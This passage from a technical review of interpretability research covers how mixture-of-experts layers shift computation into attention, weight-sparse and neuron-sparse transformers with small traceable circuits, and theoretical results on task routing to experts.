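In the first task, attention evidently did more of the computation in the models with experts than in the dense model. Without its feedforward layer, the mixture scored 44.3%, compared with about 32% for always giving the most common digit at each position. That baseline is high because the fourth output digit is 0 for 993 of the 1,000 inputs. But the mixture's accuracy was between 38 and 56% at every position, well above the 10% that guessing achieves on the first three digits. Attention also contributed more to the correct logit in the intact models, supplying about 60% of it in the mixture and about 40% in the dense model.

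The evidence from modular addition is weaker. Some of the dense models never learned the task, and their average accuracy was only 67% with all components in place. In the counting task, both kinds of model needed their feedforward layer, but attention still did more in the mixture. A simple classifier could read the correct count from the stream just after attention 90% of the time in the mixture and 76% in the dense model. Removing a component can therefore fail to reveal a change in how the model divides the work.

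Smithline and Mascioli then varied the first task's model to find the cause.

| Feedforward layer | Neurons available per token | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 11.9% |
| Narrow dense | 64 | 23.7% |
| Four experts, one active | 64 | 44.3% |
| Four experts, one active, random router | 64 | 49.1% |
| Four experts, two active | 128 | 18.7% |

The random router, which kept its initial weights throughout training, produced the same shift as a learned router, so the shift does not require experts with meaningful specialties. Results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 12.5 and 9.5 points for the two routers), so learned routing may still have a modest effect. The researchers attribute about a third of the difference between the dense model and the mixture to the smaller number of neurons per token and the rest to dividing tokens among experts. However, these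 two causes do not simply add up, since the mixture with two active experts scored below the narrow dense layer.

An analyst who studies only the feedforward circuits of a mixture-of-experts model may therefore find little evidence of a computation that a dense model performs in its feedforward layers. If the circuits look simpler than a dense model's, one reason may be that attention does more of the computation. Schug left attention unchanged in his models and calls joint analysis with attention an important next step.

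The size of the effect in large models is unknown. Smithline and Mascioli used tiny models, mostly without normalization, and the differences shrank when they included it. They also made the experts narrower to keep the total number of parameters constant. When they instead made each GLU expert wide enough to match the dense layer's computation per token, accuracy without the feedforward layer fell from 41.7% to 18.3%.

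Their GLU models raise a separate problem for neuron-level circuits. Networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as waves, and in ordinary layers each neuron tends to respond to one frequency. On average, a neuron's main frequency accounted for 0.34 of its response in the dense models and 0.17 in the GLU models. The GLU models still represented the waves, but as combinations of neurons. Schug's layer also multiplies two functions of the token, so its neurons might have the same problem, although nobody has tested this.

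### Sparse weights

Researchers can also make circuits small by training the whole model, including attention, to have sparse weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They distinguish this from the sparsity of mixture-of-experts models, and call those models weight-dense because nearly all of their weights are nonzero. An expert that runs is therefore as densely connected as an ordinary layer.

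The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target, with every other node held at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

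The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first feedforward layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused it to use too many. The frozen map of one input could not have predicted either error because it takes the attention pattern as given, whereas the sparse circuit includes the weights that produce the pattern.

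Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day. They chose these circuits because they seemed simple, but they think even the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Their weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. They suggest combining weight sparsity with experts, partly for efficiency and partly because using fewer parameters on each token might let a model have more nonzero weights without returning to superposition.

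### Sparse neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited the number of active neurons. Their main model has five layers and, like Schug's, learned from TinyStories. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the eight largest values. There is no separate router, because a neuron's own activation determines whether it runs. If the eight neurons stay the same and their values stay positive, the layer is linear in x, with a circuit of rank at most 8. Unlike in Schug's layer, no gating weights vary along with the token. But the layer has to compute all 8,192 values before discarding most of them, so its sparsity does not save the computation that a mixture of experts saves.

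The researchers intend the model as a testbed in which the correct units are known. In one test, they trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, with the correct numbers of total and active units. The closest transcoder units had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true output vectors, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. Replacement layers can therefore miss the original units even when both counts are correct.

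To find circuits, they ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the expected next word and added them to the circuit step by step. They used two measures, similar to those of Arora and colleagues but based on probabilities:

F = P_circuit / P_full

C = P_ablated / P_full

F is faithfulness. P_full is the word's probability in the intact model, and P_circuit is its probability when every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero. C is completeness, which is measured with the neurons inside the circuit set to zero instead. A perfect circuit has F = 1 and C = 0, so a lower C is better.

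After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the intact model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons gives it 0.94, and removing those neurons from the model lowers it to 0.19. Removing 11 random neurons changes almost nothing.

The researchers repeated the search on 15 other prompts and stopped at 50 neurons. The circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.95 in 15 of the 16 cases, using a median of 12 neurons (range 3 to 49). The table shows six of the cases.

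| Next word | Neurons needed for F ≥ 0.95 | Completeness at that size |
|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 0.905 |
| eat | 11 | 0.198 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.606 |
| cry | 15 | 0.009 |
| door | 49 | 0.016 |
| paper | not reached with 50 | – |

The 15 neurons for "cry" are enough for the prediction and almost necessary for it. Three neurons are enough for "mirror", but without them the word still keeps about 90% of its probability. The model must have backup paths to "mirror", so the small circuit explains little of how the model predicts it.

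These sizes count only feedforward neurons, while all attention heads keep running. This measure of faithfulness also lacks the baseline in Arora and colleagues' version. If attention and the embeddings alone gave a word half of its usual probability, an empty circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.5. Measuring F with all neurons set to zero would show how much of each result is due to the circuit.

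The search also chose and tested each circuit on the same prompt, using only prompts where the model gave one next word a probability of at least 80%. Like a frozen map, each circuit explains a single prediction. Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task, so they are harder to find but can be used to predict the model's behavior on new inputs.

Sparse neurons appear to reduce performance much less than sparse weights do. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models of different widths and sparsities that a layer about 2.3 times as wide can make up for reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8. These were small models trained on simple stories, so the estimate may not hold for larger ones.

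### Circuits that exist and circuits that training finds

All of these methods rely on tasks having small circuits. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers with such circuits exist for a simplified kind of language. In this language, a task consists of sentence templates, such as "★ is in ★", and a table of facts to fill them, such as Paris and France. Let L be the maximum length of a template. There are T templates and K tasks in total, and each task has t templates and fewer than N facts.

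The first theorem concerns a dense transformer with one block and two attention heads. A model with at most LT + NK neurons can give valid next words a total probability as close to 1 as desired, and each task has a circuit of at most Lt + N neurons that gives the same output as the full model. In the second theorem, each task has its own expert of at most Lt + N neurons, and the router selects one expert per token. With K = 20 tasks, t = 5 different templates per task (T = 100 in total), L = 8 and N = 200, the dense layer needs at most 4,800 neurons and each expert at most 240.

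In both proofs, one attention head identifies the template and the position within it, and the other identifies the subject. The router uses only the template. The expert then works as a lookup table, with about one neuron for each fact and each position in a template.

The assumptions remove much of what makes real models difficult to interpret. The residual stream has 2LT dimensions, or 1,600 in the example, which is enough to give every position in every template an independent direction, so the model does not need superposition. The proof also assumes that the words so far identify the task, although the theorem does not state this condition. Nandakumar and colleagues' example includes both "★ is in ★" and "★ is spoken widely in ★". A router that ignores the subject cannot distinguish these templates after "is".

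The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The researchers trained one-block models on facts from Wikidata, with up to nine experts and more tasks than experts. The usual training objective spread each task's tokens over several experts, with or without a load-balancing penalty. Tasks clearly matched experts only when an extra term in the objective trained the router to send each task to a specified expert. With 20 tasks and seven experts, this term did not reduce accuracy, which was 91.2% with it and 89.6% without it.
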